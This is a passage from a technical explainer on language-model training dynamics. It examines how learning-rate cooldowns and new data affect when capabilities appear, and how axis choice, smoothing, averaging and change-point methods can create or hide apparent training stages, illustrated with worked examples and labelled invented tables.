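A lower learning rate can also slow learning. In Howe's experiments, halving the rate made the gap between the appearance of the previous-token head and that of the copying ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. If steps half as large simply took twice as long to cover the same distance, the gap would have doubled, so this may explain most of the learning-rate effect. A cooldown would be more likely to delay the copying ability than to produce it.

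### How an early cooldown can prevent a capability

Suppose that learning depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, as in the river valley account, and that a capability needs the equivalent of 600 more steps at the peak rate. If the rate stays at its peak, the capability appears after 600 steps. If a linear cooldown to zero over 1,000 steps starts immediately, the rates add up to the equivalent of only 500 steps at the peak rate, so the capability never appears.

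If the same cooldown starts 200 steps later, the capability appears about 553 steps into it, or 753 steps from now. Someone looking only at the scores might conclude that the cooldown produced the capability, even though the falling learning rate delayed it by about 153 steps.

Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, found a case in which the schedule had a large effect. The experiments used a model with about 78,000 parameters that stores what it reads in a fixed-size memory. The model had to recall which value went with which key in a sequence where 80% of the tokens were noise. Accuracy stayed near 3% for hundreds or thousands of steps. In some runs it then rose sharply to at least 90%, and in others it never rose.

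Ayush Tambde had reported in a blog post that changing how the model reads its memory greatly improved recall. Aquino-Michaels compared the standard and modified designs, then varied the schedule for the standard one.

| Design | Schedule | Runs that learned the task by step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cosine, ending at step 2,000 | 3 of 16 |
| Modified | Cosine, ending at step 2,000 | 9 of 16 |
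| Standard | Constant | 8 of 16 |
| Standard | Cosine, ending at step 4,000 | 11 of 16 |

Keeping the learning rate higher for longer therefore helped the standard design about as much as the modification did. Many of its runs had failed because the rate fell and training then stopped before they left the plateau. At step 2,000, another five constant-rate runs were partway through the rise, at 57% to 70% accuracy. When Aquino-Michaels continued the longer cosine schedule to step 4,000, 13 of the 16 standard runs succeeded.

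Aquino-Michaels concludes that the schedule accounts for most of the published advantage. But the modified design still helps. All 16 of its runs succeeded under the longer schedule, and in a larger experiment at constant rates it was 6.4 times as likely as the standard design to leave the plateau in any given interval. The benefit matters more on harder versions of the task, where standard runs rarely succeed.

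The larger experiment also suggests when a lower learning rate would help. Compared with runs at a rate of 0.001, runs at 0.003 were 4.9 times as likely to leave the plateau in a given interval, and runs at 0.01 were only 0.23 times as likely. If these ratios also held when the rate changed during a run, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.003 would make the run about 21 times as likely to leave the plateau in each interval, while lowering it from 0.003 to 0.001 would make it about a fifth as likely. A cooldown could therefore cause or prevent the same capability, depending on the starting rate.

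### Separating the effects of data and learning rate

Researchers can separate the effect of the falling learning rate from the effect of the new data by training four branches from one checkpoint for the same number of steps. Two branches keep the old data and two switch to the new data. In each pair, one branch holds the learning rate constant and the other lowers it. The branch with old data and a constant rate shows what would have happened without a cooldown, including jumps like the one in Index-1.9B.

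The new data must arrive while the learning rate is still high enough for the model to learn from them. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) suggests this is why training on mathematics problems at the end of the run helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. The larger model's rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero over 40 million tokens, which is only two or three batches. If a branch trained on new data with a falling rate doesn't show the capability, the rate may have been too low.

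A branch with a very short cooldown on old data helps to distinguish jitter from learning. The model has little time to learn, so a capability that appears during the cooldown was probably there already. If the capability does not appear, the result is less clear, because some jitter takes a long time to die down.

The other branch is a full-length cooldown on data with no examples of the skill. For arithmetic, researchers would remove all the calculations they could find from the old data. If the score still rises, practice is unlikely to be the reason, unless the filter missed many examples. If it doesn't rise, the model may have forgotten some arithmetic as its jitter decreased. A constant-rate branch on the same filtered data would show how much it forgets.

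The table shows invented results for a model trained at a constant learning rate until step 100,000. Each branch lasts 10,000 steps unless marked otherwise, and the arithmetic test has 1,000 questions.

| Branch | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting checkpoint) | 12% |
| Old data, constant rate | 14% |
| Old data, falling rate | 31% |
| New data, constant rate | 38% |
| New data, constant rate, last four checkpoints merged | 59% |
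| New data, falling rate | 63% |
| Old data, 500-step cooldown | 27% |
| Old data without arithmetic, falling rate | 26% |

Developers who ran only the cooldown on new data would see the score rise from 12% to 63%. Extra training explains little of this rise, because continuing to train on the old data at a constant learning rate raises the score only to 14%.

The score reaches 27% after a 500-step cooldown and 26% after a long one without arithmetic, so jitter was probably lowering it by about 15 points. The full cooldown on old data reaches 31%. The model may have gained the last 4 or 5 points through learning that happened only at the lower rate, or the short cooldown may have left some jitter. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2 points.

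The model learned more from the new data than its constant-rate score of 38% suggests. Merging checkpoints from the constant-rate branch raises the score to 59%, about 30 points above the scores after cooldown on old data. Cooldown on new data reaches 63%, only 4 points more than merging, so the lower learning rate can explain little of the gain over cooldown on old data.

The conclusion also depends on the pass mark. At 25%, the 500-step cooldown passes, which suggests the model already had the capability. At 50%, no branch trained on old data passes, so the new data were essential.

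The scoring method can also make a cooldown and new data seem to reinforce each other. Suppose a cooldown multiplies the odds of getting a token right by 1.74, new data double them, and the two effects are independent. If exact match on ten-token answers starts at 2%, it rises to 8% with the cooldown alone, 11% with the new data alone and 26% with both. The combined gain is 24 points, while the separate gains add up to 15. Checking a continuous score can help researchers avoid wrongly concluding that the new data work only while the learning rate is falling.

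### Looking inside the model before cooldown

Researchers can also test the starting checkpoint with a probe, a simple program trained to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds where the model fails, the model contains useful information that does not show up in its answers.

Aquino-Michaels used probes on models that had failed the recall task. Standard models with accuracies of about 3% to 14% still held enough information for the probe to recover 52% of the values, compared with 5% in a control that used the wrong key. In standard models that had learned the task, the probe recovered 88%.

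But when Aquino-Michaels gave the modified way of reading memory to 12 models that were still at chance, without further training, none improved. These models had stored part of what they needed but had not learned to retrieve it. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that jitter is masking a capability, because the model may still have to learn how to use the information. A very short cooldown tests the model's actual answers, so success there is stronger evidence that the capability was already present.

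### Which comparisons researchers have made

Tian and colleagues come closest to running all four branches. In the comparison where merging beat a real cooldown on benchmarks, both branches started from a checkpoint at 10.2 trillion tokens and trained on 400 billion tokens of new, high-quality data, so the new data was useful without a falling learning rate. The experiments in which merging roughly matched 100-billion-token cooldowns apparently used ordinary data, which suggests that those cooldowns helped mostly by removing jitter. The two sets of experiments cannot form a single comparison because they used different starting points and lengths.

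Whether a falling learning rate helps can also depend on when researchers test the model. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the models that scored best after midtraining had a constant rate in pretraining and a falling rate in midtraining. But after fine-tuning, the models that had kept a constant rate in both stages did best. A capability that seems to need a cooldown when researchers test the base model might therefore not need one after fine-tuning.

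Other studies compare datasets while the learning rate falls. Ostapenko and colleagues ran cooldowns of 2 to 75 billion tokens, either on old data alone or on a mix with 10% from a new source. For medical questions, web pages rewritten by a language model helped more in short cooldowns, while pages selected for quality helped more in long ones. A test branch should therefore be as long as the cooldown it is meant to explain.

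The Index-1.9B report compared cosine and warmup-stable-decay learning-rate schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. Warmup-stable-decay with curated data gave the best score. With the cosine schedule, curated data slightly lowered the score, perhaps because the learning rate was already too low for the model to adapt. Both schedules ended with a falling learning rate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of that fall.

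*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 runs that varied both schedules. In one set, a model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, mixing in the mathematical text early gave a lower loss on such text than saving it all for the end. When the learning rate was constant, saving it for the end worked best. The data schedule's effect, at least on loss, therefore depended on the learning rate schedule.

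The lowest losses came when the learning rate stayed high after the new data arrived and fell only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining time. This schedule would also make capabilities easier to date, because checkpoints saved between the data change and the cooldown would show the effect of the new data before the cooldown began.

*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that cooldowns improved the loss by a nearly constant 2.45%. Discrete diffusion models generate text by filling in or correcting many tokens at once. One might expect a constant improvement if cooldown mainly removes jitter, but a change in loss does not show whether the models gained any particular capability.

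The table shows which combinations each study tested.

| Study | Old data, constant rate | Old data, falling rate | New data, constant rate | New data, falling rate | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, ordinary data | Yes | Yes | No | No | Benchmarks |
| Tian and colleagues, new data | No | No | Yes | Yes | Benchmarks |
| *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Benchmarks |
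| Ostapenko and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | Benchmarks |
| *Index SLM Technical Report* | No | Yes | No | Yes | Benchmarks |
| *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Loss |
| *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* | Yes | Yes | No | No | Loss |

None of these studies ran all four branches from one checkpoint to test a capability that the starting model lacked. Tian and colleagues could have done so by training two more branches on ordinary data from their checkpoint at 10.2 trillion tokens, one at a constant learning rate and one at a falling rate.

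## Testing whether apparent stages are real

Many studies divide training into stages that differ in how the model behaves or works internally. Researchers usually place the boundaries at bends, jumps or flat stretches in a training curve. Those features depend partly on how researchers plot and process the curve, and these choices can create apparent stages or hide real ones.

### How the time axis changes a curve

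In the example run, the chance p of getting a token right rises more and more slowly from the first step when the training-step axis is linear, but the same values form an S-curve centred on step 1,000 when that axis is logarithmic.

The shape changes because a logarithmic axis gives every doubling of the step number the same width. The slope on this axis is t times the slope per step, which works out as

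slope against log t = 1,000t/(t + 1,000)² = p(1 − p).

This starts close to zero, peaks where p is 0.5, and then falls back towards zero, although nothing special happens to the model at the peak.

Exact match on ten-token answers follows an S-shaped curve whether training steps are plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis. The curve is steepest at step 4,500 on the linear axis, when the score is 13%, and at step 10,000 on the logarithmic axis, when the score is 39%. Dating a capability by its steepest rise can therefore give two dates that differ by more than a factor of two.

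The horizontal axis also affects how abrupt a rise looks. For a run of 143,000 steps, the table shows how much of the graph's width the single-token rise from 10% to 90% occupies.

| Curve | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis from step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Example run | 6% | 37% |
| Same curve, starting at step 50,000 | 6% | 1.4% |

Early changes in a long run look abrupt when training steps are plotted on a linear axis, and late changes look abrupt on a logarithmic one. The choice of axis does not affect the step at which a score passes a fixed level or the difference in score between neighbouring checkpoints. Researchers who claim that a change was abrupt can avoid the problem by reporting its length both in steps and as a share of the training before it.

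Some researchers, such as Du and colleagues, put pretraining loss on the horizontal axis instead. This makes runs easier to compare, because models of different sizes, or trained with different batch sizes, reach the same loss at different steps. It also partly corrects for the learning rate, since jitter both raises the loss and lowers test scores.

Plotting a capability against loss does not settle whether it changed abruptly. Suppose the loss at step t is 1.8 + 40/√t. It falls by 0.86 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but by only 0.27 between steps 10,000 and 100,000. On a loss axis, the last 90,000 steps therefore take up less than a third of the width of the 9,000 steps before them, so a capability that improved steadily over those 90,000 steps would appear to improve suddenly.

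The opposite can happen when the capability itself lowers the loss, as induction heads do. If the loss drops sharply while the capability forms, the loss axis stretches out that period, and a real jump can look gradual. Researchers also need to measure the loss on the same held-out text throughout, because a change in the training data can move the training loss even if the model has not changed.

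### Stages from the local learning coefficient

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for stages without choosing a capability in advance. It tracked the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely a model's parameters can vary without raising its loss.

To define it, take a setting of the parameters at the bottom of a dip in the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

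V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1),

where c and m are constants that depend on the shape of the dip, and λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is x² + y² + z², λ is 3/2, so reducing ε to a quarter reduces the volume to an eighth. If z has no effect on the loss, λ is 1 and the volume falls only to a quarter. In simple cases like these, λ is half the number of parameters that matter. It can take values in between when the loss is very flat in some direction.

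Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ by taking small random steps around each checkpoint while pulling the parameters back towards it:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss at the sampled settings − loss at the checkpoint),

where nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low losses. The definition requires a minimum, but most checkpoints are not at one. The estimates were stable when the pull was strong enough, though Hoogland and colleagues say that why this works is an open problem. One possible difficulty is the learning rate. At a high rate a checkpoint sits above the valley floor, where sampling may find lower losses nearby, so a change of rate could bend the curve of estimates by itself.

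To find stage boundaries, the method smooths the estimates and calculates their slope against the logarithm of the step number. It places a boundary wherever the slope is zero or dips to a low point close enough to zero. The method was applied to a language model with about 3 million parameters and to a model with about 50,000 parameters that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt.

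| Model | Stage | Steps | Changes they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language | LM2 | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common short phrases |
| Language | LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| Language | LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| Language | LM5 | After 17,000 | None |
| Regression | LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
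| Regression | LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns from the examples |
| Regression | LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalization weights fall to zero |
| Regression | LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Both trends continue |
| Regression | LR5 | After 320,000 | None |

These stages cover each whole run, so any change in the model must fall inside one of them. Changes that begin or end at a boundary are better evidence that the stages are real. The language model came closest to predicting from the current token alone around step 900. Removing its information about token positions made almost no difference to its loss before then, but raised it afterwards. The previous-token heads are weaker evidence, because they kept strengthening through both LM3 and LM4.

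Repeat runs support most of the stages. In five runs of the language model with different random seeds, the method found LM1 to LM4 every time, but split LM5 into further stages in three of the five. Five runs of the regression model all gave the same five stages. Random noise is therefore unlikely to explain the stages that recurred, but all the runs used the same analysis settings, so a bias in the method would also appear in every run. A different measure, the curvature of the loss, showed only one of the regression model's four boundaries.

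Hoogland and colleagues list the choices that affect the boundaries: the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time axis and the tolerance for a slope near zero. The time axis does not affect a boundary where a curve stops rising and starts to fall, such as the one at step 40,000 in the regression model, because the slope there is zero on any axis. But the estimate fell during both LR3 and LR4, so the boundary between them marks only a slower stretch in a long decline and can depend on the axis.

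The average of two smooth curves, t/(t + 10) and t/(t + 100,000), shows why. Its slope against log t rises to 0.125, falls to about 0.01 at step 1,000 and then rises again. The method would place a boundary there with a tolerance just above 0.01, but would find none with a tolerance of 0.005. The slope per step falls throughout the run, so it has no dip and the method would find no boundary at any tolerance.

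### Finding breaks in smooth curves

Formulas for finding breaks have a more basic problem, which is that many of them always find one. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) dates a sudden change to the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the score and Δ is a chosen distance in steps. This is the point where the curve's slope increases most. Some step always has the largest value, whether or not the curve has a break.

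The result can also depend heavily on Δ. For ten-token exact match in the example run, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the formula gives step 2,000 when Δ is 1,000 and step 5,000 when Δ is 5,000. When Δ is 10,000, it gives step 133,000, the last step it can return, because at that distance the slope never increases and decreases least at the end of the run.

Change-point detection, a family of statistical methods for splitting a series into segments, has similar weaknesses. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a language model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. For each kind, they tracked the gap between how well the model predicted grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and used two methods to find when the gap changed.

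One method, CUSUM, considers every way of dividing the checkpoints into an earlier and a later group. It chooses the division that maximises

|average gap in the later group − average gap in the earlier group|.

On a straight line, the difference between the two averages is half the total rise wherever the line is divided, so the estimated date depends only on noise. The noise is greatest near the two ends, where one of the averages is calculated from only a few checkpoints. On the example run's single-token curve, the largest difference comes at the earliest division the method allows. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, excluding the first 5% of checkpoints gives a break at about step 7,000, and excluding the first 10% gives one at about step 14,000.

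The other method came from a software package called ruptures. In its simplest form, the method fits a series of flat segments that minimises the squared error. Fitting two equal segments to a sloped straight line removes 75% of the squared error left by a single flat segment, and fitting four removes 94%, even though the line has no breaks. A penalty for extra segments guards against such false breaks only if researchers have checked the penalty on smooth curves.

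Manna and colleagues used a more flexible version of ruptures, which often gave different dates from CUSUM. For the contrast between verbs that can and cannot take an object, CUSUM placed the change at step 30,000 and ruptures at step 8,200. For the nine kinds of contrast that the model got right only late in training, the average date was step 20,367 with CUSUM and step 6,994 with ruptures.

Manna and colleagues conclude that much of the model's grammar takes shape by about steps 5,000 to 7,000. The average of the ruptures dates fits this well, but all 67 dates fall on only five values between steps 3,450 and 9,750, which suggests that the method's settings or the checkpoint spacing helped produce the agreement. Many of the CUSUM dates are at step 350, or at step 20,000 or later, as one would expect if noise near the ends of the data had influenced them.

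### Regular turns in a random walk

Researchers also look for stages in plots of a model's path through training. A model has too many parameters to plot directly, so they use principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the checkpoints differ most. A turn in the plotted path can look like the start of a new stage.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk also makes regular turns in such plots. If every step of a long walk is random and there are many more dimensions than steps, the position along component k after t of n steps is proportional to

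(1/k) × cos(πkt/n).

The first component then accounts for about 61% of the variance and the second for about 15%, so a plot of the two seems to capture most of what happened. In that plot, the path looks like a parabola that turns exactly halfway through the walk. The third component turns one third and two thirds of the way through. The timing of these turns depends only on the length of the walk.

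Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained an image classifier with about 25 million parameters for 150,000 steps, and its paths strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the classifier moved further along the first component. A simple way to check whether a turn in the path is real is to repeat the analysis on the first half of the run. A turn that reflects a change in the model should stay at the same step, while one produced by the method should move to the middle of the shorter run.

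The share of variance explained by the first component also helps test whether such curves reflect real structure. Hoogland and colleagues saw curves of this kind when they plotted how their language model represented token positions. The first component accounted for 94.2% of the variance, far more than the 61% for a random walk, so they concluded that the positions had a real structure, close to a line.

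Random drift can also affect comparisons of models' internal activity. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) chose checkpoints for closer study by plotting accuracy on grammar tests alongside the similarity of activity in each model's middle layer. For an OLMo model, they picked checkpoints at 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens and at 3 trillion. In a random walk from a fixed start, the expected similarity between time s and a later time t is about √(s/t). Pure drift would therefore give a similarity of 0.71 between 2 and 4 billion tokens but only 0.35 between 4 and 33 billion, because the second gap is larger. A low similarity is evidence of a new stage only if it is well below what drift would produce.

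### A claimed transition on a linear axis

One way to answer the objection about logarithmic axes is to look for a transition on a linear one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* does this with a model of 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The paper averages the results of five training runs of 600 epochs each. Several measures of the generated words changed direction around epochs 230 to 250.

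A linear axis rules out one source of false S-curves, but ten-token exact match is S-shaped on a linear axis too. Likewise, a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. Steady improvement at predicting letters can therefore produce a delayed rise in correct words, especially long ones, which raises the average length of correct words.

Their main statistic has a similar problem. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each window, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. They took a ratio of 1, which a Poisson distribution gives, as a sign of randomness, and a lower ratio as a sign of order. During training, the ratio fell from about 1 to below 1 for correct words and did the reverse for incorrect ones.

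However, this crossover would happen even if correct and incorrect words fell in random order. If each of the 21 words has an independent chance q of being correct, the number of correct words has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − q. For incorrect words, the ratio is q. As q rises from 5% to 90%, the ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.10 for correct words and rises from 0.05 to 0.90 for incorrect ones. The crossover shows that the model was getting more words right, but it isn't separate evidence of a transition.

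Other details are harder to explain this way. The variety of incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 before collapsing, and the ratio for correct words briefly moved back towards 1. These changes may reflect a real reorganisation, but not a very abrupt one, because the number of different correct words grew fastest from about epoch 250 to epoch 400, a quarter of the run.

### Jumps in single predictions

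Baherwani and colleagues provide stronger evidence for real jumps. They tracked the probability of one correct token in one run and saw it jump between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, so neither pass/fail scoring nor averaging over questions or runs can explain the jumps.

They also tested what had changed inside the model. An attention head's pattern is how much each token draws on each earlier one. They ran the same prompt through the checkpoints just before and just after the jump, then reran it through the earlier checkpoint with one head forced to use its pattern from the later checkpoint. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token. After testing each head this way, they took the 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced all their patterns at once.

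This recovered much of the missing ability, and replacing more heads recovered more. The result held for repeating a string, completing a word seen earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people receives something. The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed to use the right information, but did not yet attend to that information.

Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they later used for testing, which probably makes the recovery look somewhat larger than it would on a new prompt. When they repeated the selection with different strings in the 410-million-parameter model, the chosen sets still shared an average of 23% of their combined heads, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random.

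Replacing the patterns shows what the earlier checkpoint lacked, but not how quickly the model acquired it. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the change could have taken 5 steps or 900, and the heads could have changed together or one after another. Calling the change abrupt is reasonable around step 50,000, where even 900 steps is less than 2% of the training so far, but harder to justify around step 1,500, where 900 steps would be 60%.

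Experiments on artificial tasks help test whether apparent stages are real, because the researchers could follow the loss closely and knew the correct attention pattern. In one task, a small model read 16 binary digits and had to produce 16 more. Each new digit depended on whether three particular input digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each output digit stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. For one output digit, two attention heads went from spreading their attention evenly at step 2,500 to focusing on the correct input digits by step 3,000, and the loss on that output digit fell to zero in the same period.

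Adding a bias that steered every head towards the correct digits removed the plateaus, and the model learned smoothly and almost at once. On a harder version, where each output depended on eight input digits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bias but learned the task in under 1,000 with it. The search for the right pattern therefore caused the delay.

However, the task makes jumps likely. Knowing two of the three relevant digits doesn't help predict whether the total is odd or even, so a half-learned pattern barely improves the score. Many language skills, though, allow more partial progress. The runs show that sudden learning can occur under a continuous score, and the Pythia results suggest that something similar happens with simple skills in language models of up to 410 million parameters.

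Baherwani and colleagues also trained 160-million-parameter language models for 5,000 steps and tested them every ten steps. They used these runs to compare ways of starting training, but testing at the same intervals would also allow someone to measure the rise times directly. The ability to copy a string did not appear in any of the runs, so measuring its rise time would require longer runs.

### How averages and smoothing hide stages

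Even if every skill appears suddenly, an average over many skills can rise smoothly. Suppose a test covers 100 skills, each of which goes from 0 to 1 in ten steps, with onsets spread evenly over 10,000 steps. The average rises by about one percentage point every 100 steps, which looks like steady improvement. Baherwani and colleagues found that performance jumped at different times even for different prompts within the same task, so the average for a single task can also rise smoothly.

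Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a model to read labeled segments from several number sequences and then resume one of them when given its label. The model learned to predict the second value of the resumed sequence much earlier in training than the first. It could use the preceding value to predict the second, but had only the label to predict the first. The score was squared error, so pass/fail marking did not create the gap.

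A score averaged over ten values could come close to its final level while the model could not use labels at all. Daniels and colleagues saw a similar gap on a translation task in OLMo checkpoints, where the model could continue a translation before it could reliably start one. On tasks like these, researchers should plot the score separately for each position in the answer.

Plotting subtasks separately can help in the same way. In Bayazit and colleagues' results for a billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. A small bend at 1 billion tokens suggested that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before it could handle sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb.

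But researchers may not know which groups to separate. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA that looks for them automatically. It splits the loss by example and also by direction of movement through the parameters. For an example x and a direction b, the change in loss from one checkpoint to the next is approximately

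(slope of x's loss along b) × (distance moved along b) + a correction for curvature.

Adding up these changes over training gives a separate curve for each example and direction. The method then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes. This can separate two skills that affect the same example, which splitting by example alone cannot do.

A test of POLCA used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position but did not isolate carrying. In the best group, only 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. POLCA produces groups for many directions, so it has more chances to find a good one by luck, but a group with 90% already appeared in the second direction examined.

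Kangaslahti and colleagues' count of hidden breakthroughs is less convincing than their separation of carrying, which they could check against the sums themselves. They counted a group as having a hidden breakthrough if its average break came after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. By this rule, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had one, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But they located the breaks with the formula from *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, which gives a date for every curve. In a run of 10,000 steps, random dates would average about step 5,000, so a group of noisy curves without breaks could also count.

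Averaging over runs with different onsets also hides jumps. Researchers can align the runs by onset before averaging, but this can create a false peak. If every model's true accuracy stays at 40% and the runs are aligned at the first score of 50% or more, the average at that point must be at least 50%. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the questions to find the onset and the other half to plot the curve.

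Smoothing the scores from a single run can make a sudden change look gradual, much as averaging over runs does. If a score jumps by 30 points between two checkpoints, a moving average over five checkpoints turns the jump into five rises of 6 points. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, an instant change then seems to last 5,000 steps. Anyone who smooths a curve to reduce noise should also show the unsmoothed scores.

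### Testing the method on smooth curves

Researchers can find out how often their method invents stages by applying it to artificial runs that have none. The artificial runs need to share every feature of the real one that could create a false stage:

1. Fit a smooth curve with no jumps to the real run, preferably to a per-token score.
2. Read off its values at the steps where the real checkpoints were saved.
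3. Convert them to the score used in the study, such as exact match on ten tokens.
4. Adjust them for the learning rate at each checkpoint.
5. Add random errors to match the number of questions, and fluctuations like those between neighbouring checkpoints in the real run.
6. Apply the same smoothing and the same method for finding stages, with the same settings.

Repeating steps 5 and 6 many times, for example 1,000, shows how often the method detects a stage when there is none. If it detects one in 30% of the artificial runs, then detecting one in the real run is only weak evidence that the stage is real.

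Suppose a researcher reports a new stage whenever the score rises by at least 10 points between neighbouring checkpoints. The table gives the expected rate of false stages for ten-token exact match in the example run, with new questions at each checkpoint. The last row uses the version of the run that ends at step 10,000 after a 1,000-step cooldown.

| Checkpoints | Questions | Learning rate | Runs with a false stage |
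|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 steps | 100 | Constant | Almost 100% |
| Every 1,000 steps | 1,000 | Constant | 2% |
| Every 10,000 steps | 1,000 | Constant | Almost 100% |
| Every 1,000 steps | 1,000 | Cooldown at the end | Almost 100% |

The rule is reliable only in the second row. In the other rows, noise, wide spacing and the cooldown each produce a rise of 10 points on their own. The researcher could raise the threshold until no more than 5% of the artificial runs give a false stage.

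The count must also account for any search through different measures. If a researcher tries ten independent measures, each with a 5% rate of false stages, the chance that at least one shows a stage is 40%. The researcher should therefore repeat the whole search on the artificial runs, including any choice of which curve to report. If the claim is that two measures changed together, the researcher should count how often they appear to do so in runs where both are smooth.

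The choice of smooth curve affects the result. A very flexible curve can follow a real jump, in which case the artificial runs also contain the jump and the test misses it. An overly rigid curve, such as a straight line, makes ordinary bends look like stages. It is best to try several curves, including one that is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis and one that slows down from the first step on a linear axis. If a stage stands out against only one of them, the evidence for it depends on an assumption about how models normally learn.

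Researchers should also add a jump of known size to some of the artificial runs and check whether the method finds it. With the 10-point rule and a moving average over five checkpoints, an instant jump of 30 points would usually go unnoticed, because averaging would spread it into five rises of only 6 points each. If a method misses most of the added jumps, finding no stage in the real run is not evidence that learning was smooth.
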